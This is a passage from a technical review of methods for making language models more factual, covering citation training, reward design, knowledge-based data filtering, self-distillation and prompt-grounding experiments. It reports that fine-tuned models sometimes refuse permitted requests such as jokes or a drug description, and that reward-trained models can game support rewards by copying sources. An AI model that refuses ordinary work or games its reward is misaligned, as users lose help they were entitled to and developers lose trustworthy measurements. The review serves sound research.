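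3. For answerable questions, GPT-4 joined the expected claims and their citations into a preferred response. For the others, the preferred response was a refusal.
4. They ran a fine-tuned Llama 2 model on all the combinations, collected about 40,000 faulty responses, and kept the worst half as the responses to avoid.

The faults included wrong answers, answers that should have been refusals, needless refusals, redundant citations and citations that did not support the statement. The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

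Their measure, Trust-Score, is the plain average of three scores. The first measures whether the answer includes the expected claims, counting only claims the documents contain. The second measures the choice between answering and refusing, and the third measures the citations. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, 64% of which were answerable from the documents. FRONT is an earlier method of citation training.

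| Training | Questions answered | Claims | Refusals | Citations | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 99% | 62.3 | 41.6 | 66.1 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses only | 69% | 52.4 | 66.1 | 81.0 | 66.5 |
| Trust-Align | 56% | 53.9 | 65.5 | 88.3 | 69.2 |
| Trust-Align without unanswerable questions | 100% | 56.5 | 39.2 | 81.4 | 59.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses accounts for about ten of the 12.5 points gained over FRONT, so most of the benefit comes from well-supported targets and a little from the contrast with bad responses. The last row shows that a model with no refusals in its training data never refuses, even when no source supports an answer.

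However, Trust-Align answered 56% of the questions when 64% were answerable, and its score for expected claims (under "Claims") fell by eight points. On this dataset the claims score improved for only two of nine models. Song and colleagues reply that models which almost never refuse gain an artificial advantage on it, partly by drawing on memory. Their objection is fair if the documents are supposed to be the only source, but they accept that many applications call for the model to use its own knowledge.

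Trust-Score also does not check whether the documents are accurate. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) points out that such measures mostly score an answer against the retrieved documents as a whole, although conflicting documents may call for a balanced summary in one case and a firm correction in another.

### Rewarding support directly

Several 2026 methods replace the fixed pairs with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. *EvidenceRL* (2026) rewards consistency with the evidence and scores it with automatic checks instead of human preferences. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model to indicate whether its evidence is sufficient.

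They take each question's search results and make sure that the supporting passage is present in half the cases and absent in the other half. The model must then either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is insufficient, after which it may still offer a tentative answer from memory. The reward builds up in stages:

- 0 for a response in the wrong format
- 0.5 for the right format but the wrong judgment about the evidence
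- 1.5 for correctly declaring the evidence insufficient
- 1.5 + c for correctly declaring it sufficient, where c depends on how closely the quotation and answer match the reference

These reward values set a threshold for answering, like the one for guessing on benchmarks. If the model assigns probability q to the evidence being sufficient, answering from it earns 0.5 + q(1 + c) on average, and declaring it insufficient earns 0.5 + (1 − q). Answering has the higher expected reward when q > 1/(2 + c). With c = 1, the threshold is one third, so the reward favours answering. Developers of a cautious service would want to change these values. With 2,000 annotated examples, a 4-billion-parameter model achieved the best overall accuracy on the two datasets that Zhao and colleagues tested, at about a tenth of the annotation cost of earlier methods.

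A model rewarded for support can earn the reward by copying the source passage, as the ocean answer hinted. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) compares several reward schemes on long answers. All of them raised the training reward, but only the paper's own scheme, which credits supported sentences that the model wrote itself, preserved the original model's answer quality and added content. It also produced longer answers and fewer refusals than the original model. Under the main rival scheme, the model wrote fewer sentences itself, though these were just as well supported.

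### Deleting an unsupported example or repairing it

Thulke and colleagues suggest keeping examples that fail the check, searching for a passage to support each claim, and training with those passages in the prompt. They have not tested this, but it suits their data well because the annotators consulted sources but the software kept only one chunk. If the search finds nothing, they suggest that a language model could write a suitable passage. Training on that passage might still teach the model to follow its context, but a passage invented to fit a claim is not evidence for it, so the example would remain unverified.

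The other kind of repair changes the answer to fit the evidence. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) compares it directly with deletion, using doctors' summaries of hospital stays, in which 59% of the sentences failed an automatic check against the patients' notes. The researchers trained a model to fix such sentences, using well-supported ones that they had corrupted by swapping in the wrong drugs, diagnoses or procedures. The model then rewrote the unsupported sentences in the doctors' summaries, and the researchers trained summarisation models on each version of the data.

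| Training summaries | Unsupported medical terms | Supported terms recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Poorly supported summaries deleted | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported terms ignored in training | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced with source text | 5.4% | 52.4% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten, staying close to the source | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten more freely | 5.6% | 57.1% |

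Deletion halved the rate of unsupported terms but slightly reduced coverage, while rewriting improved both. The size of rewriting's advantage over deletion is less certain, because the researchers selected rewrites with one of the automatic measures they also used for evaluation. A clinician who rated ten cases saw a smaller difference between the two methods. On a five-point scale, the clinician rated consistency with the notes at 1.5 for the original data, 3.2 after deletion and 3.5 after free rewriting. Coherence fell from 3.5 to 3.3 after deletion and to 2.7 after free rewriting, possibly because rewriting sentences one at a time disrupted the account of the hospital stay.

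Deleting examples also does less harm to a large dataset than to a small, specialist one. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* cites two news collections in which a similar filter kept 99% and 66% of the examples.

Both options depend on the checker's accuracy. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) repaired finished answers rather than training data, but the checking problem is the same. Their checker caught 86% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, but the annotators had not marked 60% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers the annotators considered clean.

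Here deletion reduced unsupported content the most, the reverse of the hospital result. It kept 64% of the text, compared with 80% for rewriting. One claim read "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the possible 15-year prison term. Deletion removed both facts, while rewriting kept the supported one. In another case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its menu, which was supported but irrelevant. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether readers found the repaired answers more useful.

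## Training experiments that filter examples by what the model already knows

Filtering by model knowledge requires some way of finding out what a model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised one for short factual questions. They put each question to a pretrained model many times, each time after a different handful of worked examples, and sorted the facts into four grades:

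| Grade | How the model answers |
|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most likely answer is right whichever examples come first |
| Maybe known | Its most likely answer is right after some sets of examples and wrong after others |
| Weakly known | Its most likely answer is never right, but random sampling sometimes produces the right one |
| Unknown | It never produces the right answer |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. As it learned them, it began giving wrong answers to questions it could previously answer, and these errors rose roughly in line with the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of these errors, because by then the model had learned the question-and-answer format but few of the unknown facts.

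However, training on maybe-known facts gave better overall accuracy than training on highly known ones, so these results don't support keeping only the best-known facts. Perhaps the model needs practice retrieving facts it recalls unreliably.

The harm also depends on how the unknown facts are distributed. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught a small model about some of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes. When every training question about one attribute concerned people new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it had already learned about. The harm was much smaller when only some of that attribute's questions concerned new people and the questions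 about known people stayed in the data. When the researchers deleted the questions about known people, even a small number of unknown facts caused severe errors.

A company could run into this problem without noticing if its fine-tuning set contains a few dozen examples about a new product line and none about older products. The unknown facts would be a tiny share of the data but all of its product information. Dang and colleagues found that adding a small amount of known material near the end of training remedied the problem. They trace it to attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token influences the next one. After training on unknown facts, the person's name had less influence on the answer, and the model relied too much on the surrounding words. Training on known facts late in the process reversed this shift.

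### Estimating knowledge in longer answers

Those experiments mostly used one fact per example. But the target responses for training a chatbot are often whole paragraphs, which can mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't.

For prompts that need outside facts, FLAME (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human-written target with an answer from the base model instead of testing individual claims. It keeps the human target for other prompts, such as requests for a summary. This approach relies on the assumption that a model can write only what it knows. That is doubtful, because a base model can also write falsehoods, which FLAME then trains on.

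UNIT (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) keeps the human answer but deletes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. That probability takes little computation, but it changes with a claim's wording and position. NOVA, also from 2025, accepts or rejects whole examples by sampling several answers from the model and checking how well they agree with one another and with the target.

### Human-written and model-written training text

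*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* separates the choice of who writes the training text from the choice of how to filter it. The experiments used three models of about 7 billion parameters and covered biographies, book and film plots, and definitions of medical terms. For each subject, the researchers took either Wikipedia's text or ten answers from the model itself, and split the text into claims.

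One filter kept the claims that a small checking model judged to be supported by the Wikipedia article. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's internal activity (its "hidden states") as it processes the claim. Because the probe usually rejected more claims, the researchers trimmed the different versions of each training answer to the same number of claims. Another language model then joined the claims into a paragraph.

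After fine-tuning, they tested the models on new subjects and counted a claim as correct if Wikipedia supported it. These are the results for Mistral 7B on biographies:

| Training text | Filter | Factuality | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | None needed | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
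| Model's own | Random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own | Documents | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own | Probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Random deletion alone raised factuality by 24 points, about half of the largest gain. Random deletion ignores whether claims are true or known to the model, so this half presumably comes from shorter answers and the apologies in the training data. The other half is harder to explain this way, because the filtered versions had equal numbers of claims.

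The comparison between the two Wikipedia rows bears most directly on the dispute between the two filters. The researchers assumed that every claim in the Wikipedia text was true, so a filter by source support would remove nothing. Removing the claims that the probe rejected still raised factuality by 12 points. The best training set, the probe-filtered text, was also less accurate than its nearest rival, the document-filtered text. Wikipedia supported 85.6% of the claims in the probe-filtered text and, by definition, 100% of those in the document-filtered text.

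Training on accurate text can make a model less factual. Training Llama 2 on Wikipedia's plot summaries lowered its factuality on plots from 47.4% to 25.8%, possibly because many of the summaries contained facts that the model didn't know.

With model-written text, the probe scored higher than the document filter in all nine pairings of model and subject. The margin was 4 to 8 points on biographies and medical terms but much smaller on plots. Llama 2, for example, scored 59.2% on plots with the probe and 59.1% with the document filter. The tests used the same checker and Wikipedia articles as the document filter, which ought to have favoured the document filter.

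However, the probe doesn't purely measure what the model believes, because the researchers trained it on claims about 250 other people, labeled by the document filter. In practice, the experiment compared two ways to use sources. One checks every training claim against a document, and the other checks a sample and uses a classifier to predict the verdicts for the rest. The second method needs sources for only 250 people, rather than the 7,207 in the training set.

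Some of the probe's advantage may also come from vagueness. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the probe accepted the claim "Raumer published books", while only the document filter accepted the claim that he became a professor at the University of Halle. Equalising the number of claims doesn't equalise how informative each one is. Two annotators rated the detail of 100 biographies from the best Mistral model on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.95, and "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence" scored zero. A test on short trivia questions fits this explanation, since a one-word answer has little room to be vague. The document filter was slightly ahead on that test, 72.9% to 71.0% for Mistral, though the difference was well within the variation between runs.

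The loss of detail is large under every filter. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per biography for the original model, and about eight supported and two or three unsupported for the best fine-tuned model. Most readers would probably prefer the fine-tuned model's biographies, even though they contain less than half as many supported claims.

The training seems to have changed how the models answer more than what they know. After training only on plot summaries, Mistral's score on biographies rose from 29.6% to 68.6%, though the summaries are very unlikely to have taught it about the people in the test. It also refused 44.5% of the prompts.

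### Testing a claim by questioning the model

*Stick to What You Know* replaces the probe with direct questions. Its main method, Recall Rewrite, starts from a human-written answer and uses a stronger helper model for everything except the answers under test:

1. The helper splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim.
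3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. The helper judges whether each of the ten answers agrees with the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an agreeing answer and at most two get a contradicting one.
6. The helper rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

One training answer included the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered 27%, dark matter's share of matter and energy combined, all ten times. None of the five questions got an answer that agreed with the claim, and all five got answers that contradicted it, so the claim failed both conditions and the helper deleted it. The claim is true, so a filter that checks for source support would have kept it.

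The rule can also misjudge what the model knows. Another training answer gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. Nine of the model's ten answers had the right year, but three named the wrong city, one more than the rule allows, so the claim failed. A nearly identical claim passed because its questions happened to mention the previous capital, Kraków. Nearly a quarter of the 8,199 deletions are open to doubt, because 5% of the deleted claims had at least six agreeing answers and another 19% had no contradicting answer.

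Volunteers wrote the 3,467 prompts and answers in the source data. Recall Rewrite removed about a fifth of the claims that needed factual knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. Nobody checked the volunteers' claims against documents. Recall Rewrite keeps a claim when a person wrote it and the model recalls it, which gives some protection against errors that only one of them makes.

The researchers compared this with FLAME, UNIT and their own method, Evidence Rewrite, which takes the base model's answers and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. Evidence Rewrite therefore comes close to requiring that a claim pass both filters. The table gives results for 500 biographies. The number of unsupported claims can be calculated from the two columns before it.

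| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Claim support | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | about 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | about 9,800 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | about 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | about 2,000 |

FLAME did not help, so training a model on its own answers is not enough. Checking such answers against Wikipedia did help, as it had in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*. This suggests that selecting examples by what the model already knows and checking them against Wikipedia can complement each other.

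Recall Rewrite has the highest claim support, but UNIT may offer the better trade-off. UNIT removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Recall Rewrite removes about 4,100 more unsupported claims than UNIT, but also about 2,500 more supported ones. Choosing it over UNIT is worthwhile if a false claim does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a true claim does good, so Recall Rewrite would suit a medical service but perhaps not a brainstorming tool.

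Much of Recall Rewrite's gain comes from declining to write about obscure people. Recall Rewrite and the model trained on the original answers both wrote about 248 of the same people. For those people, the model trained on the original answers averaged 14.7 supported and 15.6 unsupported claims, or 49% support. So about 12 points of the 20-point rise come from leaving out the other people, and about 8 come from better answers about those who remain. Most of the refusals were well chosen, since fewer than 40% of the other model's claims were true for 224 of the 252 people refused. On a second test with more familiar subjects, some refusals were plainly mistakes. For example, Recall Rewrite declined to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, but the other model made 21 claims about it, all correct.

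Recall Rewrite's headline figure depends heavily on the number of refusals in the training data. Cutting them from 302 to 100 lowered its support on biographies to 43.9%, with 2,989 supported claims, so UNIT beat it on both measures. A stricter test of recall raised support to 49.8% with the same 100 refusals, so filtering claims also has an effect of its own.

### Changing only the share of known claims

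Comparisons between whole methods can't isolate the effect of unknown claims, because the methods differ in several ways at once. The researchers therefore built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, and varied the percentage of knowledge-dependent claims that the model knew:

| Known claims in training | Refusals on 500 biographies | Supported claims | Claim support |
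|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers contained just claims it already knew went on to refuse often. The unknown claims in the other models' training answers seem to have counteracted the refusal examples. This makes sense if a model can learn to refuse when it doesn't know the answer only from data that consistently follows that rule.

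Training on answers in which half the claims were known was hardly better than training on answers with none, so the benefit didn't rise steadily with the share of known claims. The experiment tested no shares between 50% and 100%, the range that matters most to developers, since about 79% of the claims in the original dataset were known. It also used a single model, and the answers with more known claims were somewhat longer, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 12.6 for the set with none.

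Recall Rewrite also made the model better at spotting questions with no answer. On prompts about invented concepts, it declined 66% of the unanswerable ones, up from 44%. But the share of its refusals that were for unanswerable prompts fell from 79% to 71%.

General abilities changed little. The average score on four benchmarks for coding, arithmetic, following instructions and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9. The arithmetic score fell by 2.3 points even though the model refused no questions, and the researchers attributed this drop to chance variation in training.

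The 3.2-point drop in instruction following has a clearer cause. The model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, such as a joke about a tax authority employee. It did as well as before on the prompts it didn't refuse. Its training data included refusals to requests like "Tell me a funny joke!" because the rewriting step had wrongly treated the answers as having too little information left. That step also turned the answer to a logic puzzle about pizza into a refusal, though it had removed no claims. A rule against refusing when no claim has failed would fix some of these cases.

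### Changing the training method instead of the data

All these filters remove unknown facts on the assumption that training on them does damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) kept the unknown facts and changed the training instead. They define "hallucination" as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so they are studying a kind of forgetting.

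Qwen 2.5 1.5B was fine-tuned on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested on held-out highly known facts. In the first epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the data), the model learned the format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell to 78%. With only known facts in the training data, accuracy stayed near 96%.

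Their main remedy is self-distillation. They train on the known facts for one epoch, save a frozen copy of the model, and continue on all the facts with a penalty for drifting away from the copy:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_distill(θ)

L_distill(θ) = τ² × average over tokens of KL( softmax(z₁/τ) ‖ softmax(z/τ) )

L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the target text. z₁ and z are the scores that the frozen copy and the current model, respectively, assign to each possible next token, and softmax turns these into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities differ from the copy's, and is zero when they match. The temperature τ, here 0.5, controls how strongly the probabilities are concentrated on the top tokens, and λ, here 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

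The penalty lets the model learn a new answer but discourages it from shifting probability among other plausible ones. In a follow-up test, applying the penalty only to the copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not reduce the forgetting.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
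|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Standard, known facts only | Not applicable | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2 and still taught the model nearly all the new facts. Attention-only training updates the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freezes the feed-forward layers, which seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. The model learned the format but almost none of the new facts, so there was little to make it forget the old ones. This has much the same effect as filtering by what the model knows, but doesn't require sorting the data. The method may be fragile, however. In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting and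 that only training a smaller part of it does, which conflicts with their own figures above.

### Why learning new facts damages old ones

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might be imitating its training data by answering every question, even when it doesn't know the answer. It might be running out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old facts about similar things because the model's representations of them overlap.

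To separate these explanations, the researchers taught the model which countries invented places are in. Some places had name-like labels built from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million random identifiers lowered it by about 4. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Imitation or a simple shortage of capacity would have caused the same damage with both kinds of label, since the questions, the answers and the number of facts were the same.

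The researchers also made labels in between by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like label with random ones. With 10,000 places of each kind, the loss followed the labels' similarity to real city names inside the model before fine-tuning:

| Label for the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
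| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each place to an answer. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of a candidate answer y for another place, such as Milan, by

δ = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ρ

where η is the learning rate, u_y and u_a are the output directions for y and for the new answer, Greece, and ū is the average direction of the model's current prediction. The last term, ρ, is the overlap between the representations of Bergadena and Milan. If ρ is near zero, Milan's answer hardly moves. Over M new facts, the predicted forgetting grows with S, which is M times the average of ρ², and is worse for facts that the model held with less confidence.

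The formula gives the right order within the table, but it can get the order wrong when the number of facts also changes. Using the similarities above for ρ, S is about 200,000 for a million random identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like labels, yet the identifiers did less damage. Either their effective overlap is far smaller than 0.45 or the formula leaves something out. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative, and the experimental contrast between the two kinds of label doesn't depend on it.

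That contrast is good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but all the held-out questions concerned facts the model had known well, so we can't infer much from it about what a model does when it never knew the answer. Imitation could still explain why a model invents a birth year for an obscure chemist, and the 302 refusals that stopped working once unknown claims entered the training data are some evidence for this. Fine-tuning on unknown facts may well cause both the forgetting and the invented answers.

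### Whether filtering is still needed

Restricting training to known facts has a cost that the headline results miss. Kaplan and colleagues also tracked held-out facts from the lower grades, with these approximate accuracies:

| Held-out facts | Before fine-tuning | Standard | Self-distillation | Known facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 93% | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| Maybe known | 64% | 43% | 58% | 60% |
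| Weakly known | 15–17% | 14% | 13% | 4–5% |

Training only on highly known facts preserved recall best for facts in the first two grades, but it cut recall of weakly known facts by about two thirds. The overall loss was small because weakly known facts were only about 5% of the questions. The drop fits the earlier finding by Gekhman and colleagues that a model benefits from training on facts it recalls unreliably.

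The problem looks milder on realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, without sorting them by what the model knew. Under standard training, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest value any run reached, but only 2.6 points below the original model. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 1.7 points below that highest value, and judges preferred the model's answers about as often as those from standard training. The accuracy figures rest on 229 questions, so a difference of one or two points means little.

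Later stages of training can also reduce hallucination. *Stick to What You Know* also tested the public versions of OLMo 3 7B. Their support on biographies rose from 31% after supervised fine-tuning to 52% after preference training and reinforcement learning, with many more refusals. Recall Rewrite brought the same base model to 47% with fine-tuning alone. The comparison isn't controlled, because the public versions were trained on different data, and the study didn't test whether combining the two approaches would improve support further.

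So a developer who only wants to preserve a model's existing knowledge may not need to filter, because self-distillation preserves most of it and also lets the model learn new facts. The evidence for filtering is still stronger when the aim is a model that writes long answers and declines when it doesn't know. Kaplan and colleagues did not measure refusals or test answers about unfamiliar people, and neither study compares the two approaches directly.

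Self-distillation also weakens the case for deleting true claims that are new to the model, since the model can learn them while losing little of its other knowledge. But the self-distillation loss treats true and false new facts alike, and the invented locations show how readily a model learns false ones. Developers who train this way therefore have more reason to check the examples against sources.

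## Experiments that put correct, incomplete or false text in the prompt

Adding text to the prompt does not change a model's weights, so its effects are easier to isolate than those of fine-tuning. A researcher can ask the same model the same question with correct text, text that lacks the answer, and text that gives a wrong answer. Any difference between the responses then comes from the text or the instruction that accompanies it.

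### Correct text

Correct text helps most when it is short and direct. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions. The models answered 47.9% of the questions correctly from memory and 98.7% when the prompt included a short passage stating the answer. This is close to a best case, since the models had nothing to search through and only needed to pick a letter.

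Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, made the reading harder. They assembled 920 pairs of documents on 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. One document in each pair supports the answer backed by scientific evidence and the other contradicts it. The documents average 2,347 words. The table gives the accuracy of five of their models, in percent:

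| Model | No document | Correct | Incorrect | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gained 20 points when given a document that supported the right answer. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on medical text, gained about nine. But Llama itself and Qwen lost between six and eight points. Always answering "no" would be right in 73.5% of the cases, and Llama with a correct document did worse than that. The smallest model that Zhang and colleagues tested answered "yes" most of the time once it had a document, and a weaker bias toward "yes" may explain the losses for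 Llama and Qwen.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, on 125 questions about a knowledge graph. The graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, location, Suwon". The standard prompt contained 50 triples. The score, F1, measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

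| Facts in the prompt | Instruction | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Use only the facts | 0.579 |
| None | Use only the facts | 0.035 |
| None | Answer as well as you can | 0.299 |
| Correct | Use the facts and your own knowledge | 0.627 |
| About something else | Use only the facts | 0.005 |
| About something else | Use the facts and your own knowledge | 0.231 |

A grounding instruction requires the model to answer only from the supplied text. In the second row, the prompt includes this instruction but contains no facts to use. The models mostly follow it, so their score falls almost to zero. Correct facts raise the score by 0.544 over that baseline, but by only 0.280 over what the models score when they are free to use their memory. About half of the apparent gain therefore comes from barring the models from using their memory in the baseline.

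Canedo still prefers the baseline with the matching instruction, because it changes only the facts. An earlier version of the analysis compared grounded answers with free recall, which made the facts look harmful on questions that take three or four steps. Canedo retracted that finding because the two conditions differed in their instructions as well as their facts. This is right as experimental design, but a company deciding whether to replace an ordinary chatbot with a grounded one is choosing between those two conditions, so the smaller figure is probably more useful to it.

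On the harder of the two question sets, where the prompt contained the answer for only 16 of 43 questions, the grounded models scored 0.270, compared with 0.427 from memory. Irrelevant facts did much less harm than missing ones. When Canedo kept the triples that led to the answer and replaced the rest with facts about an unrelated subject, F1 changed by only 0.003.

### Text that lacks the answer

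Researchers need an exact definition of sufficient context to study gaps systematically. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question Q and a text C as having sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ to Q is plausible given the information in C.

Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Ali could live in Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The label measures completeness, not truth, so a text that gives a false answer also counts as sufficient.

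Joren and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro assign the labels from one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then labelled three standard question sets and found that 55.4% of the cases in one, Musique, lacked sufficient context, even though the passages come with the dataset.

The strongest models of the time, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly answered 35–62% of the questions for which the text was insufficient. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, and sometimes it guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. In other cases, the text supplied one missing piece of information and the model filled in the rest from its training. Many correct answers remained after the researchers excluded questions that a model could answer without any text. A system that declines whenever the text is insufficient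 would lose these correct answers.

When the passages were insufficient, the models also tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined, especially on questions that required combining several facts. Supplying passages made them decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop was desirable, since the passages did answer some of the questions.

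As a remedy, Joren and colleagues used a small statistical model to determine when the language model should abstain, based on the sufficiency label and the language model's own confidence. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%, and developers can adjust the threshold for abstaining to suit the application.

A more recent experiment suggests that missing text is the easier problem. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on two standard question sets. In one condition, all five passages in the prompt came from a real search, but none contained the answer. When told to abstain if the context lacked enough information, the models answered at most 1% of these questions. Without that instruction, they answered fewer than 4% in five of the six pairings of model and question set,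 and 26.7% in the sixth.

These small models are no more capable than the ones Joren and colleagues tested, so the set-up presumably explains much of the difference. Setiawan told the models to use only the context and made every response begin with a choice between "answer" and "abstain". But with five good passages in the prompt, this explicit rule lowered the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the answers it removed had been correct.

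### True text that does not apply

A passage can also be true and complete but concern the wrong year, place or person. Wang and colleagues built their questions to measure this. One question is about Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25. The correct passage gives that figure, the out-of-scope passage correctly gives the rate on January 1, 1998 as $5.15, and the false passage gives $5.15 for 1997. The out-of-scope and false passages therefore support the same wrong answer. The answer options also include "Insufficient information".

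The main score is the percentage of questions on which a model switches to the planted wrong answer after reading the passage, counting only questions it answers correctly from memory. With the out-of-scope passage alone, the average was 29.3%. OLMo 2 13B raised this average considerably, and the other five models averaged 20.6%.

The rate depended heavily on the type of mismatch. It was 73.6% when the passage concerned a different entity with the same name, such as another Adams Township in Ohio, but 7.6% for general questions in which the location differed. A collection with leaflets for the adult and children's versions of one medicine could easily produce the first type. The rates may be higher with real documents, because the test passages stated their scope explicitly.

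Adding the correct passage reduced the rate to 0.9%. This fits Canedo's result with surplus triples. For a search system, finding the right passage seems to matter much more than excluding near misses.

Wang and colleagues asked the models in a separate request whether the out-of-scope passage applied to the question. The models correctly said no in only 62.4% of cases, and even in those cases they chose the planted answer 20.3% of the time.

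The researchers then tested a stricter instruction that told the models to use only evidence that applied to the exact question, not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the evidence was inadequate or contradictory. Each cell gives the percentage before and after adding the instruction. The remaining responses chose another wrong option.

| Text in the prompt | Right answer | Planted wrong answer | Declined |
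|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.7 → 91.3 | 0.6 → 3.1 | 0.2 → 0.8 |
| Out of scope | 56.8 → 7.0 | 29.3 → 15.1 | 12.2 → 77.9 |
| False | 17.9 → 13.9 | 75.4 → 69.4 | 6.4 → 13.2 |
| Correct and out of scope | 98.8 → 93.8 | 0.9 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 2.0 |
| Correct and false | 77.1 → 42.3 | 21.0 → 12.6 | 1.7 → 44.5 |

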